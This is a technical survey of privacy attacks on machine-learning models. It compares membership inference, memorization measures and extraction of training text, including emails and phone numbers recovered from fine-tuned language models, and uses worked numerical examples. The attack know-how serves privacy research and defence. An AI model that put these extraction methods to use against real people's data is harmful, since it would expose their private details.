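In *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025) narrowed the performance gap for the worst-served groups in a dataset, then checked whether leakage fell. One of their datasets shows waterbirds mostly in front of water, so a network can learn to classify birds by the background and misclassify a waterbird photographed on land. At a false positive rate of about 3%, LiRA correctly identified 31% of members in the most exposed group and 3% in the least exposed.

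Two training methods designed to help such groups reduced the difference between training and test accuracy for the worst-served group, but LiRA still identified 31% of that group's training examples under one method and 33% under the other. One of the methods retrains only the last layer, so whatever the earlier layers stored stays in place.

Zhang and colleagues report that memorization scores did not fall either, and conclude that memorization, not overfitting, explains the leakage. Their leakage result is firmer than their memorization result, which needs an explanation. By Feldman's identity, a group's average label memorization should shrink along with the gap between its training and test accuracy if its test images come from the same source as its training images.

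### Loss curvature as a cheaper signal

Estimating memorization scores takes thousands of training runs, so researchers look for signs of memorization in a single model. One possible sign is input loss curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends when the input changes slightly. The loss is fairly flat around a typical cat photograph, because the model trained on many similar ones. Small changes to the pixels can alter the loss steeply when the model fits an image only because it trained on that image.

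Ravikumar and colleagues estimate curvature by adding a tiny random disturbance to an image, measuring how much the gradient of the loss changes, and averaging over ten disturbances. This takes about a thousandth of the computation required for memorization scores. On ImageNet, the images with the lowest curvature were typical of their class, and those with the highest were rare or difficult.

They also proved an upper limit on label memorization:

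label memorization ≤ expected curvature without the record ÷ L + c

where L is the maximum loss and c is the same for every record. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, memorization and curvature did rise together in a nearly straight line, except at the extremes. But the theorem does little to explain this. The constant c includes a generalization error multiplied by about four times the number of training records. With 50,000 records and a gap of tens of points, the limit is far above 1, the highest possible score, and so rules nothing out. The plots also show the maximum curvature within each of 50 groups of images, which hides how well curvature predicts the score of any single image.

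Another theorem sets an upper limit on average curvature under differential privacy, and this limit includes the factor 1 − e^(−ε). Ravikumar and colleagues trained private networks with ε from 5 to 100, and a curve derived from the theorem closely fitted the curvature they measured. But the factor only rises from 0.993 to 1 over that range, so nearly all of the curve's shape comes from a separate formula for the maximum loss, which they had fitted to the same networks. Curvature is useful for finding records that a model has probably memorized, but these tests are weak evidence for a theoretical link between curvature and privacy.

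### An attack as a measure plus a decision rule

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues extend the case for sameness from classifiers to language models. In their account, an attack is a memorization measure, meaning a comparison with a reference, plus a rule for acting on it. The planted address patient4713@example.org, to which the model gives a probability of 1 in 1,000, shows how one probability serves three attacks:

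| Decision rule | Attack | The same comparison as a measure | The planted address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Answer "member" if the excess over the reference is large enough | The excess itself | 10 times as probable as for a model trained without the note |
| Rank | Guess candidates in order of probability | Exposure | Found on the tenth guess |
| Search | Sample until the text appears | Chance of extraction per try | 1 in 1,000 |

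Each rule also works in reverse, so an attack's result on a text measures how strongly the model has memorized that text.

What counts as memorization depends on the reference model. If the reference is a general language model, a model fine-tuned on medical notes will assign higher probability than the reference to new medical notes, so the comparison will flag notes that neither model was trained on. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues instead split the data at random into halves and train one model on each, so the effect of anything that can be learned from both halves cancels out. The excess log probability that a model assigns to an example from its own half, relative to the other model, equals counterfactual memorization when averaged over random splits and training runs. A single pair of models gives a noisy estimate, but needs two training runs instead of hundreds.

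They warn that a shared core "does not make these measures interchangeable". In a membership test, the attacker already has the text and tries to tell whether the model was trained on it, while in extraction the attacker has to get the model to produce the text from a given prompt in a limited number of tries. A high score on one therefore does not guarantee a high score on the other.

Memorization and leakage are the same when both are measured by comparing models trained with and without the same record, but not under every use of the word "memorization". A model can recite "Ozymandias" even when counterfactual memorization and membership leakage are close to zero for any one page containing the poem. Similarly, the fixed rule for even and odd numbers fits every record without revealing any of them.

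### The privacy onion effect

Even where memorization and leakage are the same, a record's memorization score depends on the training method and the rest of the dataset as well as on the record itself. The dependence on the rest of the dataset makes exposed records hard to remove.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, identified the training images most vulnerable to membership inference, removed them, and trained new models on the rest. The removal exposed a new layer of images that had previously been safe from the same attack. An image's vulnerability therefore depends partly on which other images are in the training set.

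Feldman's definition suggests one way this can happen. Suppose the treatment worked for Anna despite terrible blood results, and for Ben despite rather poor ones. The model learns from Anna's record that patients like Ben can recover, so even when trained without Ben's record, it predicts his outcome correctly 70% of the time. With his record, it is correct 97% of the time, and his memorization score is the difference, 0.27. The hospital then deletes Anna's record because hers is the most exposed. A model trained without either record predicts Ben's outcome correctly only 20% of the time, so his score rises to 0.77, although his own record hasn't changed.

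Adding other records to the training data can also raise a record's memorization score. When Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained a model on the 20 favorite-number examples alone, the loss on held-out data was lowest after one pass, and they stopped there. When they mixed in the 2,000 ordinary examples, that loss kept improving for several more passes, and the model saw the secret numbers again in each one. The model memorized the numbers far more strongly in the mixture than when it trained on them alone.

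Memorization and leakage still rise together in these cases, since Ben's membership advantage rises with his score. But a hospital can't make its model safe by deleting a fixed list of memorized records. After it deletes the most exposed patients' records and retrains the model, it has to repeat the audit on everyone who remains, including the patients who looked safe the first time.

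## Leakage without overfitting or label memorization

The third premise is that nobody can extract information from a model that the model has not stored. Testing this requires a definition of "stored" that can be checked without running a privacy attack. Two candidates are a large generalization gap and a high label memorization score. If the premise holds under either definition, a model without the corresponding property should leak nothing.

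### A change in confidence

Suppose the hospital's model correctly predicts that treatment will work for a certain patient, whether or not her record was in the training data, so her label memorization score is 1 − 1 = 0. But models trained with her record are 99% confident in the prediction, and models trained without it are 90% confident. An outsider who answers "member" whenever the confidence is above 97% is always right about her.

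Real confidences vary from one training run to the next. On the logit scale, 99% is 4.6 and 90% is 2.2, so including her record raises the logit by 2.4. If the logits have a standard deviation of 0.5, a threshold halfway between the two means gives a membership advantage of 98 points. If the standard deviation is 1, the advantage is 77 points, even though her label memorization score is about 0.01.

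If every patient were like her, the model would have almost no gap in accuracy but a gap of about 0.10 in log loss. The example therefore refutes the premise for label memorization and for the accuracy gap, but a team that tracked log loss would have had some warning.

Long, Bindschaedler and Gunter (2017), in *Towards Measuring Membership Privacy*, proposed a measure that does detect such a shift. It is the smallest ε for which removing the record changes no predicted probability by more than a factor of e^ε. Removing this patient's record changes the probability of the correct outcome by a factor of only 1.1, but it raises the probability of the wrong outcome from 1% to 10%, a factor of 10, so ε is at least 2.3. They suggest not publishing a classifier if any record's value is above 1. For neural networks trained on shopping histories, the measure correlated at 0.89 with the accuracy of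 the best attack.

The example proves that such leakage is possible, but not that it is common. When Li and colleagues attacked CIFAR-100 networks with LiRA, the attack identified fewer training images at lower label memorization scores, so large shifts may be rare among images with scores near zero.

A model's confidence can also reveal membership when its parameters hold nothing about the patients. Tabular foundation models learn from simulated tables, then make predictions about a new table by taking its labelled rows as input, without further training. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on two of these models, TabPFN and TabICL, using clinical records from a maternal health dataset. The models' confidence alone was enough to tell, with close to 100% accuracy, whether the most exposed record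 was among the input rows. The system keeps those rows, or a representation of them, to make predictions, so the leaked information is stored outside the parameters.

### Tracing a person from averages

Label memorization does not apply to a published table of averages, because the table does not predict labels. Suppose a clinic records 10,000 attributes, each coded +1 or −1, for each of 100 people with a rare condition. It publishes only the average of each attribute across those people. In the general population, both values are equally likely and the attributes are independent.

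An outsider who has someone's 10,000 values can test whether that person was in the group by multiplying each value by the published average for that attribute and adding up the products.

A stranger's values are independent of the averages, so the products tend to cancel and the total is about 0. An average of 100 such values has a spread of 1/√100 = 0.1, so the sum of 10,000 independent products has a spread of √10,000 × 0.1 = 10.

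A member's own value has a weight of 1/100 in each average. The value times itself is 1 whether it is +1 or −1, so it adds 1/100 to each product. Over 10,000 attributes these additions come to 100, and the spread is still about 10. If the outsider answers "member" when the total is above 50, each kind of error happens about 3 times in 10 million.

With n people and d attributes, a member's total is about d/n, a stranger's is about 0, and both have a spread of about √(d/n). The distance between them, measured in spreads, is

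(d/n) ÷ √(d/n) = √(d/n)

| People (n) | Attributes (d) | Distance in spreads | Membership advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 10 | over 99.9 points |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 38 points |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 4 points |

The averages reveal almost nothing about an individual attribute. A guess based on the sign of the average is right about 54% of the time for a member, compared with 50% for a non-member. Membership becomes nearly certain only when all 10,000 attributes are combined.

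The averages overfit only slightly. If they are used to predict each person's values, the mean squared error per attribute is 0.99 for members and 1.01 for strangers, a gap of 2% that most practitioners would ignore. The example refutes the claim that a small gap means little leakage. It is consistent with the less useful claim that leakage requires some gap in some loss.

Nor does the leak depend on unusual people, since everyone in this example is equally exposed. That changes when some attributes are rare. Azize and Basu (2024), in *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?*, derived the exposure of a particular record for large n and d and independent attributes. In place of d/n, the formula has

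(1/n) × sum over attributes of (person's value − population average)² ÷ population variance

If 10% of people have a certain trait, it adds 9 to the sum for a person who has it and 0.11 for a person who doesn't. Each attribute adds 1 on average over the population, which gives d/n again. People with many rare traits are the most exposed.

### From genetics to noisy averages

The best-known case of this leak comes from genetics. *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (Gaucher, Linder et al., 2026) traces the attack to 2008 work by Homer and colleagues. Genetic studies were publishing the share of participants with a medical condition who carried each of many genetic variants. Homer's team showed that anyone with a person's genetic data could work out whether that person was one of those participants, and therefore had the condition. The US National Institutes of Health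 then took the aggregate data off public websites, according to *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models* (Long, Bindschaedler et al., 2018).

In 2009 Sankararaman and colleagues treated the attack as a statistical test and derived the best possible version for exact averages. In 2015 Dwork and four other researchers showed that an attack of this kind, which they called tracing, can also work on inexact averages, however they were produced, as long as they are accurate enough.

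Gaucher and colleagues explain why the attack can work even when the published averages are distorted. Any group of 100 people differs a little from the population by chance, and the attack detects members because each member's data contributes to that difference. Someone who distorts the averages before publishing them does not know the population's true averages, so they cannot choose a distortion that cancels the difference. A member's expected score therefore stays near d/n. Distortion makes a stranger's score more variable, but the attack still works as long as the typical error in each published average is well below √d/n.

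In the clinic's case, √d/n is 1, as large as the attributes themselves. Suppose the clinic adds random noise with a spread of 0.5 to every average, five times the natural sampling error. A stranger's total now has a spread of 51 instead of 10, but a member's total is still about 100, which leaves an advantage of about 67 points.

The argument assumes that the publisher doesn't know the population averages in advance. A clinic that knew every attribute was evenly split could publish 10,000 zeros, which would be accurate for the population and leak nothing. In real genomes, neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together rather than independently, so 10,000 variants provide less evidence than the formula suggests.

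### A stable algorithm built to leak

Averages leak by accident. Yeom and colleagues proved that someone who wants a model to leak can make it reveal nearly all its members with almost no extra overfitting. They start from any stable training algorithm, where stable means that replacing a record barely changes the expected loss on it. On average, that change is the same as the generalization gap. Their theorem states that someone can alter the algorithm so that

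gap after the change ≤ limit on the original gap + knB ÷ 2^d + μ

advantage of a matching attacker = 1 − μ − 1 ÷ 2^(mk)

Here n is the number of training records, B is the maximum loss, and d and m are the numbers of bits needed to encode an input and a label. μ is the chance that a newly drawn record is already in the training set, which is normally tiny. The designer chooses the whole number k.

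Suppose the hospital has 1,000 records, each with 100 bits of blood results and a yes-or-no outcome, and uses the 0-1 loss. Apart from μ, setting k to 20 raises the limit on the gap by less than 10⁻²⁵ and gives the attacker an advantage of 99.9999 points.

The theorem assumes that the number of possible inputs is finite, the loss has a maximum, and no two different records share the same input. Most importantly, it assumes that the attacker and the algorithm's designer cooperate. The altered model gives practically the same answers as the original on ordinary patients, so the change adds practically nothing to label memorization either. The proof allows the altered algorithm to return any kind of program, but Yeom and colleagues also applied the same principle to training convolutional networks, a standard type of image classifier. The attacker could tell whether a record had been in these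 networks' training data, and the networks remained nearly as accurate.

This refutes the claim that leakage requires overfitting, but not the claim that it requires storage, because the designer deliberately put membership information into the model. It also does not show how much ordinary training leaks. In practice, a hospital that uses closed training software from an outside supplier could not treat a small generalization gap as evidence that the supplier had not hidden membership information in the model.

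### Exposed records in models that generalize well

Ordinary training can also expose a few records in a model with a small gap between training and test accuracy. In a 2018 study, Long and colleagues looked for records that a network represents differently from nearly all others. For each one, they tried to infer whether a target model had trained on it, much as offline LiRA does, using reference models trained without that record. They repeated the attack on 100 target models, half of them trained on the record.

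The attack targeted 16 images selected as vulnerable from 20,000 images of handwritten digits. It identified these images in about 74% of models, and 93% of its positive answers were right. It was much less successful on the other two datasets, succeeding in only about 3% of models for 5 patients in a breast cancer dataset and about 5% for 13 people in a census dataset.

These records may well have had high label memorization scores, as unusual records often do. If all 16 digits were fully memorized and no other image was, average label memorization, and therefore the gap, would be only 0.08 percentage points. The study is good evidence of leakage without noticeable overfitting, but weak evidence of leakage without label memorization.

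One of its results is harder to explain by label memorization. For one person in the census data, the attack never succeeded when it queried the model on that person's own record. When it queried artificial records whose predictions shifted if the person's record was in the training data, it succeeded in about 15% of models, with no false positives. Comparing models trained with and without a record can miss this kind of leak if the comparison covers only their outputs on that record.

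Some studies use "not overfitted" more loosely. Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, report a membership advantage of 15.4 points on a CIFAR-10 network that they consider well generalized. Its accuracy was 99.9% on training images and 91.8% on new ones. That is a gap of 8 points, which by the theorem of Yeom and colleagues already guarantees an advantage of 8 points. Their results on a dataset of shopping records show how closely average leakage can follow the gap:

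| Training method | Gap in accuracy (points) | Membership advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.2 | 13.9 |
| Label smoothing | 10.6 | 16.4 |
| Early stopping | 7.3 | 10.4 |
| Strong regularization with dropout | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 2.38 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The attacks behind these figures apply one threshold to every record, so the advantage could be low even if a few people are exposed. The pattern may also not always hold. *Membership Inference Attacks and Generalization* (2022) found that attacks were generally more accurate on models with larger generalization gaps, but that the relationship reversed among models of the same architecture.

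More training data reduces exposure, but slowly. Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, studied transfer learning, in which someone adapts a network already trained on other data. They analyzed a simplified classifier that averages the training examples in each class and compares new inputs with those averages. With S examples per class, a record makes up 1/S of its class average, so its own effect on its score is proportional to 1/S. Chance differences between the other examples make the score vary by an amount proportional to 1/√S. Dividing one by the other gives the same kind of rule as for the clinic's averages:

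true positive rate − false positive rate ≈ constant ÷ √S

The constant depends on the record and the chosen false positive rate. Having a hundred times as many examples per class should cut exposure to a tenth.

In experiments that retrained only the last layer of real networks, the results roughly followed this rule on average, but not for the most exposed record. On a two-class set of tissue images, the trend for that record implies that a hundredfold increase in data would cut its exposure only to about 29% of its former level. Tobaben and colleagues estimated that bringing leakage down to the limit that differential privacy guarantees with an ε of 1, at a false positive rate of 10%, would take 160 images per class for the average record and about 7 million for the most exposed one. The second figure extrapolates far beyond their data. Networks trained from scratch also leaked more than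 the fitted trend predicted, and the rule may not apply to them.

### Widening the definition

A defender of the third premise can reply that all of these models memorized something. The patient's record affected the model's confidence, each person in the clinic's data makes up a hundredth of every average, and Yeom and colleagues' altered model contains membership information by design. Khalil and colleagues likewise attribute the leakage from their well-generalized network to memorization of unusual images. Heat maps provide some independent support, suggesting that the network relied on irrelevant details of those images, such as a red net in front of a cat.

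The reply works if a record counts as memorized whenever it leaves any trace in the model, so that training with it and training without it lead to different distributions of models. Some membership test on the whole model has an advantage exactly when those distributions differ, and Azize and Basu define membership leakage as the advantage of the best such test. Under these definitions, a record is memorized exactly when it leaks to an observer with full access, so no experiment could show otherwise.

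Some theoretical work uses a definition close to this one. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (2026) describes research that quantifies memorization as conditional mutual information. In the usual version, a researcher draws n pairs of records and flips a coin for each pair to choose which record to train on. Memorization is the number of bits, from 0 to n, that the trained model reveals about the coin flips. This definition is useful for proving how much information an accurate model must retain, but it already measures membership leakage, because the coin flips decide which records are members.

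The wide definition has several drawbacks. It counts almost every record used in ordinary training as memorized, including Mary's record in the smoking study. If a clinic publishes the average of one evenly split attribute for a million people, each person's record counts as memorized, although the best membership advantage is about 0.04 points. Distinguishing this case from the one with 100 people and 10,000 attributes requires a measure of how much each person's record is memorized, and the natural measure is the membership advantage itself.

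The wide definition also makes it circular to say that a model leaks a record because it memorized it, since memorizing the record then just means leaking it. The claim is testable if memorization instead means a high label memorization score.

Calling this leakage memorization can also lead people to the wrong remedy. Someone who hears that a model has memorized its data may look for odd records to remove or try to reduce overfitting. Removing odd records would not protect the 100 people in the clinic's data, because none of their records is odd. The clinic would have to publish fewer averages, include more people or add a lot of noise.

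Finally, the wide definition can miss memorization of text that appears in many places, such as "Ozymandias". A model that can print the whole poem may count as having memorized almost nothing from any one page under the with-and-without test, because it could have learned the poem from the other pages.

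## Extraction and membership inference measured on the same language models

A language model can recite "Ozymandias" even when membership inference can't determine whether any particular page containing the poem was in its training data, but this example depends on the poem being famous. To find out whether one test can also succeed where the other fails on ordinary records, researchers have to run both extraction and membership inference on the same models, and preferably on the same texts.

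If a model outputs a long passage that is too unpredictable to generate by chance, the passage was in the training data. A successful extraction therefore also establishes membership, though it doesn't show which copy of the text the model was trained on. For this reason, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues treat extraction as the stronger evidence, and in principle the harder to obtain, in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. Extraction also recovers the text itself rather than just a yes or no. Yet they report that reliable membership inference on large language models is extremely difficult and extraction relatively straightforward, which is the opposite of what one would expect if membership inference were just an easier version of extraction.

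### Detectable members that nobody can extract

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) at a scale that most researchers had considered too computationally demanding. They trained over 4,000 models similar to GPT-2, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on web text. For each attack, they gathered twice as many texts as one model needed and trained every model on a random half, so each text was in the training data of about half the models. They settled on 128 reference models per attack because doubling that number hardly improved the results.

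One comparison of membership inference with extraction used a model with 140 million parameters that had seen each of about 7 million texts once. LiRA's AUC was about 0.68. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores, 713 were members. A random choice would have included about 500, so the attack did better than chance, but nearly three in ten of its top-scoring texts were not members.

Hayes and colleagues then gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. For the member that was easiest to extract, the probability was about 1 in 100,000. The formula for repeated tries gives the number an attacker would need for a 90% chance of success:

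1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ = 0.9

n = ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − 0.00001) ≈ 2.303 ÷ 0.00001 ≈ 230,000

The other 712 members would take even more tries. (The paper gives the negative log-probability of the easiest member as about 5, which leads to 230,000 tries only if the logarithm has base 10. With a natural logarithm, about 340 tries would be enough.)

This experiment shows that there can be good evidence that a text was in the training data without a practical way to extract it. Hayes and colleagues conclude more broadly that the two risks do not correlate, but the experiment covers only the texts with the highest LiRA scores, so it cannot show whether texts with low scores were easier or harder to extract. A small model trained on each text once may also have very few extractable texts of any kind.

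A model may have memorized a text even if an attempt to extract it fails. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compares the probability of a training text with the probabilities of similar texts that the model has never seen, and counts the training text as memorized if its probability exceeds a threshold set by the unseen ones. For Llama 3.1 70B and 50-token passages from books, the thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. A passage with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ would therefore count as memorized, but an attacker making a million tries a second would need about 73 years for a 90% chance of seeing it. For this reason, Cooper and colleagues call a text extractable only if it passes the threshold and an attacker would almost certainly obtain it within a realistic number of tries.

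### How likely a text is and how much training helped

The apparent relationship between the two risks also depends on which membership score a researcher uses. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on the Enron emails, calculated each text's probability of extraction, and compared it with four membership scores:

| Score | What it uses | Adjusts for how predictable the text is |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | The model's loss on the text | No |
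| Min-K | The log probabilities of the least likely tokens | No |
| Zlib | The loss relative to the text's size after compression | Yes |
| Reference loss | The loss relative to that of a model trained on other data | Yes |

The two unadjusted scores followed extraction more closely than the two adjusted ones. Attack strength does not explain this, because reference loss was the best of the four at identifying members but followed extraction the least closely.

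The explanation lies in what the scores measure. A text's loss depends on how likely the text is under the trained model, and so does its chance of extraction. An adjusted score measures how much more likely the text is than it would have been anyway. Two invented emails show the difference:

| | Form letter | Odd personal email |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the last 50 tokens under the reference model | 20% | 10⁻⁴⁰ |
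| Probability under the fine-tuned model | 60% | 10⁻³⁰ |
| Increase | 3 times | 10 billion times |
| Tries for a 90% chance of extraction | 3 | 2 × 10³⁰ |

Ranking by raw loss puts the form letter first, which is the right order for extraction. For membership inference, the odd email should come first, as it does under reference loss, because the form letter would have been likely even if the model had never seen it. Liu and colleagues use the same distinction to prove that neither risk limits the other.

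Raw loss and extraction agree partly because both are computed from the same token probabilities. The agreement was stronger for longer passages. Short passages often occur in both member and non-member texts, which makes it harder for any membership score to separate the two. The experiment covers only one small model and one collection of emails.

Using the email addresses and phone numbers they had planted, Noor and colleagues tested whether a membership score can identify which members an attacker can extract. Their membership test, Window-Based Comparison, looks for signs of memorization in short stretches of text. In some models it separated members from non-members with an AUC above 0.96, but its AUC for predicting which members they could extract averaged only 0.544 across models and training methods.

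That contrast overstates the difference, because the two figures come from models trained with different settings. Comparing the same models, without any privacy protection, gives a less dramatic result:

| Model | Membership test: members against non-members | Membership test: extracted against other members | Raw loss: extracted against other members |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
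| Gemma-2-2B | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| VaultGemma-1B | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.51 |

The clearest case is Gemma-2-2B, where the membership test identified members fairly well but did no better than chance at picking out the extractable ones. The test failed at both tasks on Gemma-3-1B, so that result is little evidence of how membership inference and extraction are related. Raw loss predicted extraction better than the membership test did in three of the four models, consistent with Liu and colleagues' results, but it did not predict extraction well in any of them. Greedy decoding has to get every token right, so a value with a low average loss can still fail at one digit.

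### Exact addresses behind a weak average

Maricato tested membership using only sampled text, as an outsider without access to probabilities would have to. The members came from the training portion of the Pile, a public collection that Pythia was trained on, and the non-members came from the Pile's official test portion, so the two groups should differ very little. Maricato sampled continuations of each document's opening and scored how closely they matched the real continuation or resembled one another.

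A simple classifier that used only the documents, without querying Pythia, reached an AUC of 0.646. Adding the score for matching the real continuation raised this by 0.009, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.009 to 0.024. On average, the samples did not detectably help identify members.

Yet sampling from Pythia-6.9B reproduced the exact email address or telephone number in 83 of 500 other training documents. This count excludes strings that the model also produced after an unrelated prefix, because a model may print some strings, such as a well-known company's support address, in almost any context. The model reproduced about 80 of the 300 email addresses after their real prefixes, and 64 remained after this exclusion.

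The control cannot rule out a good guess based on the real prefix. If the prefix names Jane Doe and her employer, a model might produce "jane.doe@" and the employer's domain without having been trained on the document. An unrelated prefix lacks those clues, so the address would pass the control. Running the same test on documents outside the training data would show how often this happens, but Maricato reports no such test for addresses. Cooper and colleagues ran one on ten-token endings of Wikipedia passages, which may be about as long as an email address. OLMo 2 32B, an openly documented model, reproduced the endings of passages outside its training data about 24% as often as those of training passages. Some of the 83 identifiers could therefore be guesses, though a telephone number is harder to guess than an address built from a name.

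For longer text, Maricato did compare members with non-members. Pythia-2.8B reproduced at least half of the five-word sequences in the held-out continuation for 18% of members and 4% of non-members. Almost all of the difference came from computer code, where the rates were 67% and 11%. On Wikipedia, general web pages and scientific papers, the rates for members and non-members were nearly the same.

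These results show that a model can reveal people's contact details even when a membership test on it performs close to chance. They do not show that the 83 documents were hard to identify as members, because Maricato ran the main membership comparison on different documents and used weak tests that lacked reference models trained with and without each document. LiRA, which uses such models, might have flagged many of the 83.

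### Sorting extracted text with membership scores

Attackers have combined extraction and membership inference since the attack on GPT-2. They generate a large amount of text, then use a membership score to choose the passages most likely to come from the training data. If both methods measured the same thing, better membership scores should make extraction work better.

Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, tested whether membership inference helps with extraction on GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters. They took 1,000 passages that each occur once in the training data, from a benchmark whose creators deliberately chose fairly easy cases. For each 50-token prefix, they generated 20 endings and used a score to choose one. Choosing the most likely ending was correct for 50.8% of the passages, and the best of ten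 other scores reached 51.0%. With 15,000 passages, the figures were 49.0% and 49.2%, and the improvements were equally small for larger models.

We would expect this from the distinction between likelihood and improvement. When a model has memorized an ending well enough to print it, that ending is usually already the most likely of the 20, so adjusting for how predictable it would have been without training doesn't help find it.

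The scores helped more with a second task, deciding whether the chosen ending was correct. Plain likelihood separated right endings from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.826, while a score that compares the ending's likelihood with and without the prefix reached 0.879. With thresholds set to accept 5% of the wrong endings, the comparison score accepted 41% of the right ones and plain likelihood accepted 37%. This task differs somewhat from the usual membership test because the "non-members" are the model's own mistakes rather than documents it never saw.

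*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) suggests its stronger score could substantially improve extraction if attackers used it as the filter. The results of Al Sahili and colleagues suggest a stronger score could still help somewhat in confirming extracted text, but little in ranking candidates. On two fine-tuned models, plain likelihood already confirmed extracted phone numbers with an AUC of about 0.91, and no other score clearly beat it on both.

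The 2026 paper also reports that switching from fine-tuning all the model's parameters to LoRA, which adjusts a small number of added ones, cut the share of members detected from 83% to 1.5%. But Noor and colleagues and Al Sahili and colleagues used LoRA for all their fine-tuning, and their models still printed many of the planted or real contact details. The models and data differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it is a reason not to treat a low detection rate under LoRA as evidence that nobody can extract the data.

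### A licence copied a thousand times

The same model can be open to one attack and resist the other. Jagielski (2024), in *NYC Privacy Day Fall 2024 Talk Notes*, names three things that separate extraction from membership inference: near-duplicates in the training data, data poisoning (an attacker adding records to change the model's behavior) and the order of training.

Extraction and membership inference results differ most clearly on near-duplicates. For example, a model might train on 1,000 program files that all begin with the same software licence, with each file's copy counted as a separate record. If the model prints the rest of the licence 95% of the time when given the first line, extraction is easy.

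Now suppose an outsider wants to know whether one particular copy of the licence was in the training data. Without it, the model would still have seen 999 others. Assume, roughly, that each doubling of the number of copies adds 0.5 to the logit of the model's chance of completing the licence. Going from 999 copies to 1,000 is 0.0014 of a doubling, so it adds only 0.0007 to the logit and raises the chance from 94.997% to 95%. If the logit varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best membership test based on it has an advantage of about 0.06 percentage points. Membership inference on a single copy is therefore barely better than guessing, even though extraction succeeds about 95% of the time.

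If all the copies count as one record, the comparison is between 1,000 copies and none, and membership is obvious from the model's output.

Repeating a single record makes both extraction and membership inference easier, because its copies are either all in the training data or all left out. When Hayes and colleagues trained a model for ten passes over the same data, LiRA's AUC rose from 0.57 after the first pass to 0.80 after the last. Noor and colleagues likewise kept every copy of a value out of training when they used it as a non-member.

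Two of these studies appear to conflict, possibly because copies are hard to count in real data. Al Sahili and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3.2-1B on Enron emails and extracted 33.5% of the phone numbers in emails that appeared only once in the training data. Noor and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on planted values and extracted only 16% of those that appeared five times. People often put their phone number in the signature of every email, so a number in an Enron email that appeared once may also have been in many other emails. Differences in the training settings could also explain the conflict.

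### Removing duplicates

If near-duplicates help extraction and hide membership, removing them should do the reverse. Recent experiments have not clearly found either effect.

Maricato found no clear difference in leakage between Pythia-2.8B and its deduplicated version, and the two models mostly revealed the same identifiers. Before the control for common strings, both models reproduced the identifiers in 77 documents, only the standard model did so in another 9, and only the deduplicated model in another 13. For membership inference, *AttenMIA* (2026), which infers membership from a model's internal attention patterns, found that deduplication made a negligible difference for every model and dataset in its tests.

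Liu and colleagues warn that careless deduplication "can backfire". They found that some distinctive texts are easy to extract, and the texts that remain after deduplication may be more distinctive. They inferred this risk from the texts in one experiment and did not test it by training models with and without duplicates.

These results don't refute the effect of repetition, which Noor and colleagues demonstrated by planting the same values at different frequencies. Deduplication may leave much of the repetition in place. A program that removes near-identical documents will keep two emails with different contents and the same signature, so the telephone number in the signature still appears twice. The deduplicated Pythia model also trained on part of its data an extra time, which put some repetition back.

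There is a similar explanation for deduplication's small effect on membership inference. Deduplication should make membership easier to detect only for documents that had near-duplicates. If most documents in a test had none, the average would barely change, even if membership became much easier to detect for a few.

### Unusual records

Jagielski presents duplication and poisoning as two examples of a wider pattern in which membership inference works better on outliers and extraction works better on typical data. In the poisoning example, an attacker adds records that resemble a target record but have wrong labels. The target then conflicts with these records, so including it in training changes the model more, which makes its membership easier to detect. The wrong labels also make the model less likely to produce the correct answer, which makes extraction harder.

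Newer evidence supports the claim about membership inference. Hayes and colleagues found that LiRA was more successful on texts with rarer words. It was also more successful on longer texts, but earlier research had linked length to extraction too, so length does not distinguish the two attacks.

The claim about extraction is only half right. Liu and colleagues found two kinds of easily extracted text in their fine-tuned GPT-2 model. One was simple and repetitive, such as form emails and standard notices, as Jagielski's account predicts. The other was highly distinctive text that resembled little else in the data. After the beginning of such a text, only a few continuations may be likely, so the model can often produce the right one. Liu and colleagues measured the risk from an idealized attacker who can choose the best sampling settings for every token, so ordinary users would extract less.

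An unusual text can therefore be safe from extraction or very exposed to it, depending on how strongly its beginning determines what follows. A random code in an odd note is hard to extract if the model has learned it only slightly, while a strange passage that the model has learned well may come out word for word. In the same experiment, membership inference depended mostly on how much fine-tuning had raised a text's probability compared with the reference model, and little on the text's complexity.

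### Training order

Large language models often train on most of their data only once, so some texts come early in training and others near the end. Jagielski notes that early texts are often harder to identify as members, because later training partly overwrites their effect. Order seems to matter less for extraction.

Hayes and colleagues confirmed the first part on their 140-million-parameter model, where LiRA was more likely to identify members seen towards the end of training. But the chance of identification varied by more than 15% even among texts from the same batch. For many texts it was close to 50%, so a different random order of the data could change whether the attack classified them as members.

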